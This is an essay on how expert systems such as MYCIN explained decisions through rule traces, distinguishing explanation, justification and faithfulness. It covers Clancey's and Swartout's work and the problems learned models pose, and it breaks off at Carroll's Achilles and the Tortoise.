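# Explanation as a trace of inference rules: what it would mean for a machine-learning system to justify a decision

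## What is a trace of inference rules, and how did early expert systems explain themselves with one?

An inference rule is a statement of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this", which a system can apply to facts. In the 1970s and 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers built many programs, called expert systems, out of such rules. They interviewed specialists in a narrow field, wrote down what the specialists knew as a few hundred rules, and had a computer apply the rules to new cases. Because people had written every rule and the program could record each one as it applied it, anyone who doubted a conclusion could ask for the rules that had led to it and read them. This record is a trace, which lists in order the rules or steps a system actually used to reach an output. Darlington similarly describes the rule trace of these early systems as a history of the rules that the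 program invoked while it ran.

Most AI systems now in use learn from data and contain no written rules, so they cannot print a trace of the rules behind a decision. Such a trace is still the plainest model of how a machine can account for its decisions. Whether a learned system could do the same, and what people would gain if it did, depends on what the old traces contained and why people could rely on them. MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford University, is a good case to study because its builders described its explanation facility in great detail.

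### A program made of rules

MYCIN advised doctors on which antibiotics to give patients with serious infections, at first blood infections and later also meningitis. At a terminal, the doctor answered questions about the patient, the cultures the laboratory had grown and the organisms in them. The program then printed a list of likely organisms and recommended a drug and a dose. According to Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, it eventually had about 500 rules.

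Under Rule 009, if an organism is gram-negative and is a coccus (a round bacterium), there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*. The gram stain is a dye test that sorts bacteria into two large groups, gram-positive and gram-negative. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion.

MYCIN chose which rules to try by backward chaining. It started from the conclusion it had to reach, found the rules that could yield it, and treated their conditions as new conclusions to reach in turn. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* follows one such search from the start. Rule 092 governs the whole consultation, and its first condition is that some organism requires treatment. Rule 090 concludes that one does if it is causing significant disease. Five more rules bear on significance, and one of them, Rule 038, counts an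 organism as probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule can determine which part of the body a culture came from, so the program asks the doctor. For laboratory findings, the program asks the doctor first and uses rules only if the doctor does not know.

Because the program searches this way, it normally asks a question only when a rule needs the answer, and it can show that rule to a doctor who wonders why the question matters. Shortliffe admits one exception. The program asks a few standard questions at the start, before any rule needs the answers, because doctors found it annoying when the basic questions did not come first. He argues that the rules would have led to these questions anyway.

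The explanation facility began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter in the group's book on MYCIN, Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in LISP, the system's programming language. At their weekly meetings, the group noticed that the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a doctor. Randall Davis then turned the command into WHY, added a second command, HOW, and built the record that let both commands draw on the whole chain of rules. The group later surveyed 200 physicians about such programs, and good explanations ranked as the most important requirement.

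### WHY, HOW and "You said so"

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes part of a consultation in which the doctor keeps interrupting the program. The fifteenth question is whether the patient's illness with ORGANISM-1, the program's name for the first organism from the culture, is a hospital-acquired infection.

When the doctor types WHY instead of an answer, the program first prints its interpretation of the question, because "why" can mean several things and the designers did not want to process free English at this point. It then explains that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. Next it prints Rule 037, separating the conditions that already hold from the one still open. Three hold: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, which means that it can grow with or without oxygen. The fourth condition, still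 to be established, is that the patient did *not* acquire the infection in hospital. If that also holds, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. The program prints the rule's minor conclusion, weak evidence (0.1) for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, last because it does not bear on the category.

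With a second WHY, the user moves up a level and asks why the category matters. The program replies that it will help to identify the organism, and shows Rule 003. One of the rule's conditions, that the blood culture came from a sterile source, already holds. The other is that the organism agrees with at least one member of its category in certain properties. If it does, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.9) that each matching member is the organism in question. The rule's English is hard to follow. The printout gives the properties as "air conformation", which apparently runs together two separate things, the organism's need for oxygen and its growth pattern.

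The doctor then asks about the conditions that the program listed as settled. Each line of an answer is numbered, so the doctor uses "HOW 1.3" to ask how the program established the third condition of the first answer, that the organism is facultative. The program used Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for "facultative" and 0.2 for "anaerobic" (growing only without oxygen). The doctor then asks "HOW 1.1", about the gram stain. The reply is "You said so", with a reference to question 11.

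It is the shortest reply in the dialogue, and it shows the limit of what a trace can cover. Every branch of the reasoning goes back to something the doctor typed. If the laboratory misread the stain, the doctor can follow the trace to the entry that introduced the mistake, but nothing in the trace will mark that entry as wrong.

### The record behind the answers

The WHY and HOW commands both read from the history tree, which the program builds during the consultation. Each node records a goal, such as the identity of ORGANISM-1, and what the program did to reach it, including the question it asked, the rules it tried, whether each rule succeeded and, if one failed, the condition that stopped it. When a condition raises a new goal, that goal becomes a branch below. In the example of Scott and colleagues, the top node is the identity of the organism, with a note that Rule 009 failed and Rule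 003 succeeded. Rule 003 required the category, so the category is the next node down. The program used Rule 037 to find the category, and that rule required the hospital question, which is the node below. WHY moves up the tree one level at a time, and HOW moves down it.

The tree also records failures, so the program can answer questions about what it did not conclude. When a doctor asks why it ruled out streptococcus, the program replies that only Rule 033 could have led to that conclusion, and that it never tried the rule because the rule requires a coccus. It ruled out a coccus because the organism is definitely a rod, and certainty about one shape excludes the others. In another case, the doctor asks why Rule 112 was not used, and the program prints a circular chain of dependencies. The organism's identity depended on a comparison with an earlier organism, which depended on the need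 for oxygen, which depended on the category, which in turn depended on the identity through Rule 112. The program had dropped the rule to avoid circular reasoning.

A list of goals and rule numbers would mean little to a physician, so the program translates its rules into English. The programmers built the rules from a library of about 60 basic functions and gave each function, and each medical term, a fragment of English with blanks in it. For example, the fragment for an organism's identity is "the identity of" followed by a blank, which the program fills with "the organism". The program uses these fragments to turn the stored condition `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)` into a sentence about the gram stain of the organism. It describes the strength of the evidence according to the certainty factor: "strongly suggestive" from 0.8 upwards, "suggestive" from 0.4 to 0.8, and "weakly suggestive" below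 that. The programmers therefore did not have to write new text for a new rule made from existing components.

### The arithmetic of certainty

The numbers in the trace follow a few simple formulas. A certainty factor runs from −1, for a hypothesis that the evidence refutes, through 0 to 1, for one that is certain. To find how strongly a rule supports its conclusion in a particular case, the program takes the weakest of the rule's conditions and multiplies its certainty by the rule's own factor:

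certainty of the conclusion = factor of the rule × certainty of the weakest condition

Suppose that in the consultation above, the doctor was sure of the stain and the shape, and now answers that the infection did not come from the hospital. The least certain condition of Rule 037 is then that the organism is facultative, which Rule 027 established with a certainty of 0.8. Rule 037's own certainty factor is also 0.8, so the program concludes that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae with a certainty of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The conclusion is therefore less certain than either the condition or the rule.

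Often more than one rule supports the same hypothesis. If the first gives it a certainty of *x* and the second, taken alone, would give it *y*, the program combines them as

*x* + *y*(1 − *x*)

With 0.4 and 0.5 this comes to 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The second rule adds a fraction of what remains between the first value and 1, so the total can never pass 1, and the order of the two rules makes no difference. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the MYCIN book, gives the same formula for two positive factors. A reader can also use the formula to work out what a single rule contributed, which the trace leaves implicit. When a doctor asks how the program concluded that an organism is *E. coli*, the answer lists running totals, and the last entry shows Rule 003 raising the total from 0.55 to 0.74. That rule must have contributed about 0.42 on its own, since the increase of 0.19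 is about 0.42 of the 0.45 that remained.

Contrary evidence was harder to handle. At first the program added up the evidence for and against a hypothesis separately, then subtracted the amount against from the amount for. Eight or nine favourable rules might bring the amount for to 0.999, but a single unfavourable rule at 0.8 would then reduce the result to 0.199. The group thought this absurd, and from about 1977 the program divided the difference by one minus the smaller of the two amounts, which gives about 0.99 in this example.

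The figure of 0.199 did damage because MYCIN treated a condition as true only if its certainty was above 0.2, a threshold the programmers had chosen by trial to keep the program from pursuing very weak leads. The threshold can also hide doubt. In a second dialogue, which van Melle prints, the doctor asks WHY three times and reaches Rule 090, which says it is definite (1.0) that the organism requires therapy if certain conditions hold. The program lists one of these conditions, that the identity of the organism is *known*, as already established. A HOW question traces this to Rule 084, which concluded with a certainty of only 0.29 that the organism was a group A streptococcus. By Shortliffe's definitions, "known" means only that the certainty of the leading hypothesis exceeds 0.2, and the arithmetic then treats the condition as fully certain. The trace is accurate at every step, but a doctor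 who stopped at "already established" would have overestimated the program's evidence.

In 1979 William Clancey and Gregory Cooper tested how much the exact values of the rules' certainty factors mattered by rerunning ten meningitis cases with the factors rounded to coarser and coarser scales. With five intervals between 0 and 1, the list of organisms changed in three cases and the recommended therapy in none. With only two intervals, so that every factor became 0, 0.5 or 1, nine of the ten lists changed, but seven patients would still have received the same drugs. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* attributes this partly to the fact that one drug often covers many organisms. Ten cases is a small sample, but the results suggest that a reader of the trace should pay more attention to which rules fired than to the exact values of their factors.

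*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* shows that the original definition of certainty factors is inconsistent with the formulas used to combine them. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, recommend replacing them with a representation that has a firm basis in probability theory. A trace can still be accurate despite these flaws, because its job is to record the calculations the program made, including any doubtful ones.

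### Why the printed rules are the rules that ran

An explanation can be fluent and sensible but have nothing to do with how the result was produced. MYCIN's design left little room for this, at least as far as the rules were concerned, so its builders did not have to test for it. As van Melle points out, a MYCIN rule is executable LISP code. The program runs that code to draw the conclusion and generates the English explanation from the same code, so changing a condition in Rule 037 changes both the program's behaviour and its explanation.

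Unlike a manual, which can go out of date, WHY showed the doctor the rule the program was using. Shortliffe's description of the program also includes a Rule 037, but that one requires an organism that grows with oxygen and has no condition about hospitals. Somebody had evidently revised or renumbered the rules between the two publications. A doctor who looked up Rule 037 in the older text would have read a rule that the program no longer had under that number.

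The guarantee has limits. People write the fragments of English, and a badly worded fragment will misdescribe a rule that runs correctly. A more serious limit concerns the interpreter, the part of the program that decides which rules to try and when to give up on them. Scott and colleagues state that the explanation program never reads the interpreter's code. Its programmers wrote what they knew about the interpreter into a set of small routines, each able to answer one type of question. When the program explains that it never tried Rule 033 because one condition was already false, the failed condition comes from the record, but the "because" comes from a programmer's understanding of how the interpreter works. The trace reports the rules faithfully by construction, but its account of the interpreter's decisions is accurate only as long as programmers keep these routines up to date. Had someone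 changed the interpreter and forgotten the routines, the answers would have gone wrong without any warning.

Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, call MYCIN's answers accurate about "a portion of its reasoning" and add that a user who wants the whole must ask for every rule the program used. They also complain that the rules often leave out the medical mechanism behind them, which matters when someone wants more than a record of the rules used.

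### Explaining a decision and justifying it

The word "explanation" has several meanings. MYCIN's builders could safely treat them as one, but anyone discussing learned systems has to keep them separate. Van Melle writes that the explanation program provides "explanations and justifications" for what MYCIN does, as if one always came with the other.

An *explanation* is an account of why or how an output came about. If a vase broke because a cat jumped onto the shelf, the jump completely explains the broken vase, but it would be odd to ask whether the jump justifies it.

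A *justification* is an account of why a decision or belief is right or acceptable, whatever caused it. Suppose a driver presses the brake by accident just as the light ahead turns red. The red light justifies stopping, but it played no part in her stopping, so an accurate account of how the car came to a halt would leave it out.

Philosophers make a related distinction between two kinds of reason. A *motivating reason* is the consideration on which an agent acted. Suppose a man leaves a party at half past ten because he believes the last train goes at eleven. He has misread the timetable, and the train goes at midnight, but any explanation of why he left still has to mention the eleven o'clock train. A *normative reason* is a consideration that actually counts in favour of an action or belief. Suppose a woman at the same party has a child at home who has just fallen ill, and nobody has told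 her. The child's illness is a strong reason for her to leave, although it cannot motivate her yet.

Given these distinctions, MYCIN's printout is an explanation. It is also at least part of a justification if Rule 037 is sound medicine and the doctor's answers are true, because the conditions it lists then count in favour of the conclusion. The printout can serve both purposes because the specialists who supplied the rules were trying to write down good medical inferences, and the program ran on what they wrote. Nothing in the mechanism ensures that an explanation is also a justification. If a specialist had supplied a rule based on superstition, the program would have applied it and printed it in the same way. Few people would say that MYCIN had motivating reasons of its own, but whether today's learned models have them is disputed.

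*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the output. A cook who writes down each ingredient as it goes into the pot has a faithful recipe, even if the soup is bad. If she instead copies the ingredients from the cookbook, forgetting that she had run out of leeks, her recipe is a less faithful account of this soup, though it may be the better one to follow.

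A *post hoc explanation* is produced after the output, by a different process from the one that produced the output. A common human example is a press officer who explains a minister's decision to reporters without having been present when it was made. He may be right, and may even understand the minister's motives better than the minister does. But the reporters cannot assume he is accurate just because he speaks for the ministry, and would have to check his account against the minutes or with the people who were there.

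MYCIN's explanations were drawn from a record of its reasoning, even though a completed conclusion always preceded a HOW answer and the explanation program was separate from the one that conducted the consultation. The consultation program recorded its steps in a history tree as it ran, and the explanation program looked up the relevant steps and translated them. Only the answers about the interpreter, which used a hand-written "because", were closer to justifications supplied separately from the reasoning.

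### When there are no written rules

Suppose a hospital wants a program to do MYCIN's job but, instead of interviewing specialists, fits a neural network to its records of many thousands of past infections. The records include the stain, shape, site and eventual identity of each organism. The result is a learned model, a system whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters fitted to data rather than from rules people wrote. A network's parameters are called weights. To classify a new case, the network turns the patient's data into numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer, which repeats the process. The last layer produces a number for each possible organism, and the network chooses the one with the largest number, in this case *E. coli*.

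An engineer could log every multiplication the machine performed. The log would be complete and faithful, since it would contain the actual numbers the machine computed, whereas MYCIN's trace did not cover the interpreter. But a doctor who asked HOW would get a few million lines of arithmetic. A weight of 0.37 between two units is not a statement about bacteria, and it has no slot for an English phrase. No specialist ever put it forward as true, so the doctor could not ask one where it came from.

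MYCIN executed rules that a physician could also read and dispute, and most of what its explanation facility achieved depended on this. Ordinary training does nothing to keep a neural network's computations readable in the same way. Getting a readable account of what the network did takes a further process, whether fitting rules to its behaviour, looking for recognisable patterns inside it or having the system write out its reasoning in words. Each method yields sentences that a doctor using MYCIN would have welcomed, but the design no longer guarantees that they match what the network did, so researchers have to test the match by experiment, case by case.

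## Why is a complete list of the rules used not yet a justification?

A doctor could read every rule MYCIN printed and still not know why anyone should accept it. William Clancey had this problem soon after he joined the project in January 1975. That April he wrote an essay about one rule, which stopped the program from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he knew what all the words in the rule meant but could not understand why it was correct.

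The puzzle became a practical problem when Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. This had looked simple because specialists had supplied the rules and MYCIN could already print them in English. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 paper, Clancey reports his surprise at "how little the explanation facility could accomplish for a student". He reexamined the rules to find out what was missing.

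### The tetracycline rule

In the 1983 paper the rule is: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." (Ten years later Clancey gave the age as 7.) If a doctor asks why MYCIN has not recommended the drug for a six-year-old, a trace can supply this rule and the age that the doctor typed in. That is a full record of what the program did. The medical argument for the rule is longer:

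tetracycline in a young child → the drug binds in the growing bones → the teeth discolour → this is an undesirable change in the body → do not give tetracycline

MYCIN contained only the two ends of this chain. It had no rule about bones or teeth, so even the most detailed record of its reasoning could not have mentioned them. The step from discoloured teeth to an undesirable change depends on how people feel about black teeth rather than on chemistry, and Clancey counts this among the rule's social grounds.

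The missing steps matter most when a patient is an exception. Tetracycline stains a child's teeth, but an infection might kill the child, so a doctor may sometimes have to prescribe the drug anyway. According to Clancey, the doctor can deliberately break the rule because she understands the assumptions behind it. From the rule alone, she could not tell how serious the drug's harm would be.

Some cases fall outside the rules. *Coccidioides*, a fungus found in California's San Joaquin Valley, once caused meningitis in San Francisco Bay Area patients who caught it without visiting the valley, because unusual winds had carried it to them. A physician who knew how the disease spreads could make sense of these cases, since only the route was new. A program that only checked for travel to the valley would have had no basis for suspecting the fungus.

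### What lies around a rule

Clancey's fullest example is Rule 543, the steroids rule. It applies when the patient has meningitis, the meningitis is bacterial, the evidence about the organism is only circumstantial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids. The program then has evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

Clancey identifies three kinds of knowledge in addition to this rule, which he calls support, structure and strategy. The support is the reason the rule holds. Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. The structure is a set of classifications that connects the rule with others. Taking steroids is one way of becoming a "compromised host", a patient with weakened defences, and the three bacteria are all gram-negative rods, which are unusual causes of bacterial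 meningitis. The strategy is the plan that would lead a doctor to think of steroids at this point. After settling on bacterial meningitis, she looks for anything that widens the range of possible organisms, such as weakened defences.

Asking MYCIN a WHY question revealed none of this. The program stored all its rules in the same if-then form, although people accept them on different grounds, which Clancey sorts into four kinds.

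| Kind of rule | Example from MYCIN | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A gram-negative, anaerobic rod may be *Bacteroides* (0.6) | The known properties of a class of organisms |
| Causal | In bacterial meningitis, steroids point to *E. coli* and similar bacteria | A process in the body |
| World fact | A male patient is not pregnant | Common knowledge, including knowledge of how people live |
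| Domain fact | A drug taken by mouth and poorly absorbed has not been given adequately | The medical definition of adequate treatment |

For three of the four kinds of rule, Clancey thinks it is enough to state the property, fact or definition. Causal rules need more justification, which medicine often cannot supply. Most of MYCIN's causal rules describe complications, where doctors know which condition leads to which but do not understand exactly when. The certainty factors of these rules also generally combine the likelihood of a diagnosis with the harm of missing it. A doctor might read 0.4 as the strength of the evidence, when it may partly reflect someone's judgement about which bacteria would be dangerous to leave untreated.

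### Why this question first, and what is this condition for?

MYCIN tried the relevant rules in numerical order, and a rule's number depended on when someone had entered it. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, calls this order "completely arbitrary". In one consultation that Clancey prints, MYCIN asks about surgery, a crowded home, recent drinking, whether the infection began in hospital and, a few questions later, burns. A physician who asked these questions would probably have some reason for their order. MYCIN asks about drinking before steroids because the rule about alcoholics is Rule 535 and the steroids rule is Rule 543. The rule numbers fully explain why drinking came before steroids, but nothing justifies that order.

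On a larger scale, the order did reflect a plan. The people who wrote the meningitis rules put the condition "the infection is meningitis" ahead of "the meningitis is bacterial", so the program worked from the general diagnosis to the particular one, as a doctor might. But they recorded only the sequence, so MYCIN could not explain why it considered meningitis first, and a student could not tell this deliberate ordering from the accidental one.

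A trace also doesn't show what each condition in a rule is for. Rule 535 has five conditions: the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. If all five hold, there is some evidence for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2). The trace lists all five in the same way, but only the last is evidence about the organism. The first three restrict the rule to the right kind of case and the right stage of the consultation. The age condition keeps the program from asking whether a small child drinks. A student reading the trace could easily conclude that being an adult makes these bacteria more likely. When Clancey removed these kinds of conditions, the vast majority of the rules had only one condition left.

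Whole rules could serve the same housekeeping purpose. In another consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient, J. Smith, is a compromised host, and the doctor answers no. Rule 343 then concludes that he is not immunosuppressed, and from this Rule 395 concludes that he has not received corticosteroids, both with certainty 1.0. The steroids rule therefore fails, and MYCIN never asks about steroids. As a medical inference, Rule 395 runs backwards, from the absence of an effect to the absence of one of its causes. It is safe only if the doctor had already taken steroids into account when she said he was not a compromised host. Rules in this negative form are useful because they save questions, but a reader of the trace would take Rule 395 for a claim about drugs and immunity.

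### How much justification is enough?

Clancey may have wanted more from MYCIN than doctors can give. He reports that physicians very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct. When they did offer reasons, they did so slowly and tentatively enough that they were clearly not repeating steps they normally went through. The steps between a child's age and the decision about tetracycline are the same for every patient, so an experienced doctor need not repeat them. A program that goes straight from the age to the decision may therefore reproduce expert reasoning fairly well.

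This answers the charge that MYCIN left out part of what experts think, but it does not make the trace a justification. A doctor who can say only "we never give it to children" has not justified her decision either. She may still be right to rely on the rule, because she can find the reasons for it by consulting others in her profession or its publications. MYCIN's rule base contained no references to such sources.

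Clancey uses "explain" and "justify" as synonyms, mostly to mean making a rule clear to someone who does not understand it, but one of his examples shows why the two words are worth keeping apart. Medical students were long taught that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord points to bacterial meningitis because bacteria "eat" glucose. Biological research has discredited this mechanism, but the rule is still good, and the story still helps students remember it. A student who has heard the story applies the rule correctly and feels that he understands it, although the reason he would give for it is false.

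A second difficulty is that each reason supporting a rule is another if-then statement that someone could question. Anyone told that tetracycline binds in growing bone can ask how it binds, which ions take part and under what conditions, and Clancey notes that the answers soon reach the theory of chemical bonds. If a justification had to defend every such statement, nobody could ever justify anything.

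Clancey's answer is that people stop asking once an explanation reaches something they already accept. Few readers, for example, want to know why discoloured teeth are bad. An explanation can often reach that point by moving to more general ideas, without adding detail. In another MYCIN rule, a white blood cell count below 2.5 is evidence for *E. coli* and two other bacteria. A teacher can explain that such a low count is a form of weakened immunity, which makes the patient a compromised host, and that bacteria already living in such a patient's body can infect him. Clancey wrote a small program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis in this way, tying each to a step in the usual course of an infection. For the rule about alcoholics, it explained that drinking can let organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs and that it lowers the patient's defences.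 The program left the reader to supply the remaining steps, such as the passage of the bacteria through the blood to the brain.

Where an explanation should stop depends on the reader. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, describe a prototype that stores a causal chain from overactive parathyroid glands to kidney stones, with a complexity score for each concept. Users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10, and the program mentions mainly the concepts a little above that level. A user at level 3 learns that the glands raise the calcium in the blood and that this causes stones. If that user asks for more detail, the program adds the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine. A user at level 7 who asks about the bone learns about the cells that break it down and the chemical signal that drives them. These answers all come from the same chain, but each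 leaves out something that another includes.

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, make this dependence on the listener part of the definition of explanation. They use the example of someone asking why a certain car is red. Possible answers are that it reflects light of about 625 to 740 nanometres, that somebody painted it red, that nobody painted it blue, that red is the owner's favourite colour, or that the dealer had no other colour in stock. Any of these may be a reason, but which ones explain the colour depends on whether the person asking is a pupil in a physics class or a friend who knows that the owner prefers green. On their account, a reason explains something to a person if it is at least approximately true, is relevant to her purpose in asking, and enables her to act in a more informed way. They conclude that no single answer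 from a decision system is guaranteed to be an explanation for everyone. For example, a bank's reply that "the algorithm outputted a 'no'" may be a reason why it refused a loan, but it doesn't explain the refusal to most applicants.

This is a persuasive account of explanation, and it makes the regress much less of a problem, because an explanation can stop once it meets the listener's need. It does less for justification. One of Besold and Uckelman's requirements for explanations from AI systems is that the user should feel her search for an explanation is over, and the glucose story can give a student that feeling. They also require sufficient truth, which should exclude the story, but they set aside the question of how much truth is sufficient. That question is central to justification. The damage tetracycline does to teeth is a reason not to give it to a child, whether or not the parents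 know about it. The listener affects how much of the argument a doctor needs to spell out, but not whether the argument is sound.

By 1993 Clancey himself was giving more weight to the listener. He still accepted the division into strategy, structure and support, but he no longer saw support as an objective record of why a rule is correct. He now called it a "design rationale", an account of what was wrong with the previous version of a model, given how people had used it. People could produce any number of rationales for or against a rule as circumstances changed. He also faulted his earlier work for treating the program as an all-knowing expert that hands knowledge down, when explanation is closer to a negotiation between the people involved. He writes that if he had seen this in 1975, he would have given MYCIN to the students and challenged them to defeat it with new cases from the clinic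 and explain why it failed each time.

That is a good exercise, and its last part supports the older view more than Clancey allows. To explain why MYCIN failed on a case, a student has to find where the rules were wrong about the patient or the disease. The drug stains teeth even when circumstances make that side effect acceptable.

### Keeping the programmer's reasons

If the trace lacked the reasons for the rules, the obvious remedy was to store those reasons too. William Swartout attempted this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a program that advised on digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at slightly too high a dose. In the spring of 1979 he had medical students and junior doctors use the program and ask questions aloud. One of them asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The program's explanation routines could not produce an answer, but Swartout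 could, because he knew that the patient was about to have surgery and that surgery can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

The program's explanations came from its code and a trace of its execution. If a user asked why the program asked for the level of calcium in the blood, it replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) compares the code to a cake recipe, which a cook can follow without knowing what the baking powder is for. The code ran correctly without the medical reasons the programmer had needed to write it.

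Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the advice program and recorded how it did so. It started from two bodies of knowledge. The first, the domain model, held facts about causes. For instance, low potassium makes parts of the heart other than its natural pacemaker more likely to set the beat, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of rhythm. High calcium and too much digitalis have the same effect. The second held general principles about what to do. One principle, for anticipating a drug's toxicity, was to reduce the dose when a patient has a finding that can cause a danger the drug also causes.

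XPLAIN's program writer compared this principle with the domain model and found two matches, low potassium and high calcium. It filled in the principle's blanks with each match, which produced two smaller tasks: reduce digitalis if potassium is low, and reduce digitalis if calcium is high. It broke these down until it reached operations the computer could carry out directly, and it kept the whole tree of goals. When a user asked why the program needed the potassium level, XPLAIN went back up the tree to find the reason. It answered that the program was anticipating digitalis toxicity, that low potassium and extra digitalis both push the heart towards the same dangerous rhythm, and that the program would therefore reduce the dose if potassium was low.

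This is still a trace, but of how the program was written. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, defines a justification as an explanation of why a system's actions are reasonable in terms of the principles of its field, and the record supplies that. It also keeps the best property of MYCIN's printed rules, which is that the reasons given are the real ones, because XPLAIN derived the code from the same facts and principles that it later cited.

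Writing the reasons down also exposed a mistake. The old program had counted myxedema, a disease of the underactive thyroid, among the conditions that make a patient more sensitive to digitalis. Its trace showed that it had added myxedema to the reasons for reducing the dose and set a reduction factor of 0.67. XPLAIN's principle required a finding to add to the drug's effect on the heart, and myxedema did not fit. When Swartout read further in the medical literature, he found that the disease slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. A smaller dose could still be right for such a patient, but the program had been reducing it for the wrong reason. Nobody could have discovered this by checking the old trace against the old code, because the two agreed.

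The regress remains, however. XPLAIN could cite the link between calcium and heart rhythm but could not support it if a user doubted it, and a false entry in the domain model would have produced faulty code and a matching faulty justification. Stopping at the domain model is reasonable for a physician, who can check textbook facts herself. The method also required someone to state the medical knowledge before the program existed. Swartout considered working backward from finished code to the principles behind it, but saw that the results could be ambiguous. Such an analysis would also need about as much medical knowledge as writing the program afresh.

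### Building a separate argument for the user

Another response was to stop using the trace to explain conclusions to users. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) argued that existing explanation facilities suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than its users, because they offered little more than the detailed steps of the program's problem-solving. An engineer looking for a fault needs those steps, including the false starts and bookkeeping, but a user deciding whether to accept the conclusion needs an argument for it. Wick and Thompson therefore treated explanation as a separate problem with its own process. Given the conclusion, this process built a new line of reasoning from the evidence to the result, which could be structured quite differently from the original.

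Clancey observes that physicians use a causal story to check that everything fits after reaching a diagnosis, but seldom reach the diagnosis by tracing the causes of the disease step by step. For example, they might reason that because the patient has pneumonia, the bacteria must have entered the blood from the lungs. Mathematicians similarly publish a proof without the failed attempts that preceded it. These omissions don't make the proof worse, because readers can check each step.

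A reconstructed argument is a post hoc explanation, so it may not reflect how the program reached its conclusion. It could be excellent even if the program relied on a badly written rule. Besold and Uckelman remark that people are good at rationalising their decisions after the event, and that we do not generally count these rationalisations as adequate explanations. That seems right for explanations, but if the new argument is sound, it does justify the conclusion, whatever the program did to get there. A user who finds the argument convincing may come to trust the program, but the argument is evidence about this one conclusion and gives her little reason to expect that the program will be right again.

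### Which explanations do users accept?

By the early 1990s researchers commonly distinguished three kinds of explanation, close to Clancey's layers. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, illustrates them with a program that diagnoses a clogged fuel filter as the cause of a dead car engine. A trace cites the driver's report that the engine spluttered and the rule that a spluttering engine can mean a faulty filter. A strategic explanation gives the program's plan, which was to check three engine subsystems, starting with the fuel system because the symptoms pointed there. A deep explanation, or justification, describes the mechanism by which a clogged filter stops the engine, which is that it keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor.

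In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) tested whether the difference between a trace and a justification matters to the people who receive the advice. At the time, there was little evidence that explanations changed users' minds. In a laboratory, 20 practising auditors evaluated the output of an expert system for their field, with trace, justification and strategy explanations. Ye and Johnson based these types on a theoretical model of argument and examined how much each changed the auditors' beliefs about the system's conclusions. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed attitudes towards the system the most.

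Twenty people from one profession is a small sample, but the result fits Clancey's analysis. An auditor signing off accounts wants to know why something counts as a warning sign, and a list of rules does not explain this. Ye and Johnson expect the finding to hold in other fields where decisions rest on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to check. A persuasive but mistaken justification would also do the most harm in those fields, because users could not easily tell that the advice was wrong. Southwick had warned that some explanations leave users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it. By his standard, a better test would mix sound and unsound advice, justify both equally fluently, and count how often auditors rejected the unsound advice.

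## When does a system follow a rule, and when does it merely behave as if it did?

MYCIN's trace left things out, but the rule it printed was code that had just run. A learned model contains no such code, yet people often describe its behaviour with rules. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, imagines a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Two rules fit its answers equally well. One is that pointy ears mean a cat and floppy ears a dog, and the other is that slitted pupils mean a cat and round pupils a dog. Testing the network on a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils might show which rule describes it better, but even that rule might not correspond to anything inside the network.

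People, too, can fit a rule without following it. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) considers the rule that one should answer every email that needs an answer as soon as it arrives. A woman who replies to such an email within a minute conforms to the rule, but she may just have been bored. She follows the rule only if she replies *because* of it. A rule is an abstract object and can't itself cause her reply, so it seems that some state of hers must represent the rule and lead to the reply. The natural suggestion is that she stores the rule in her mind as a statement and consults it. Lewis Carroll identified the problem with this suggestion in 1895.

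### Achilles and the Tortoise

Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has the two characters discuss a small piece of geometry:

(A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
(B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
(Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

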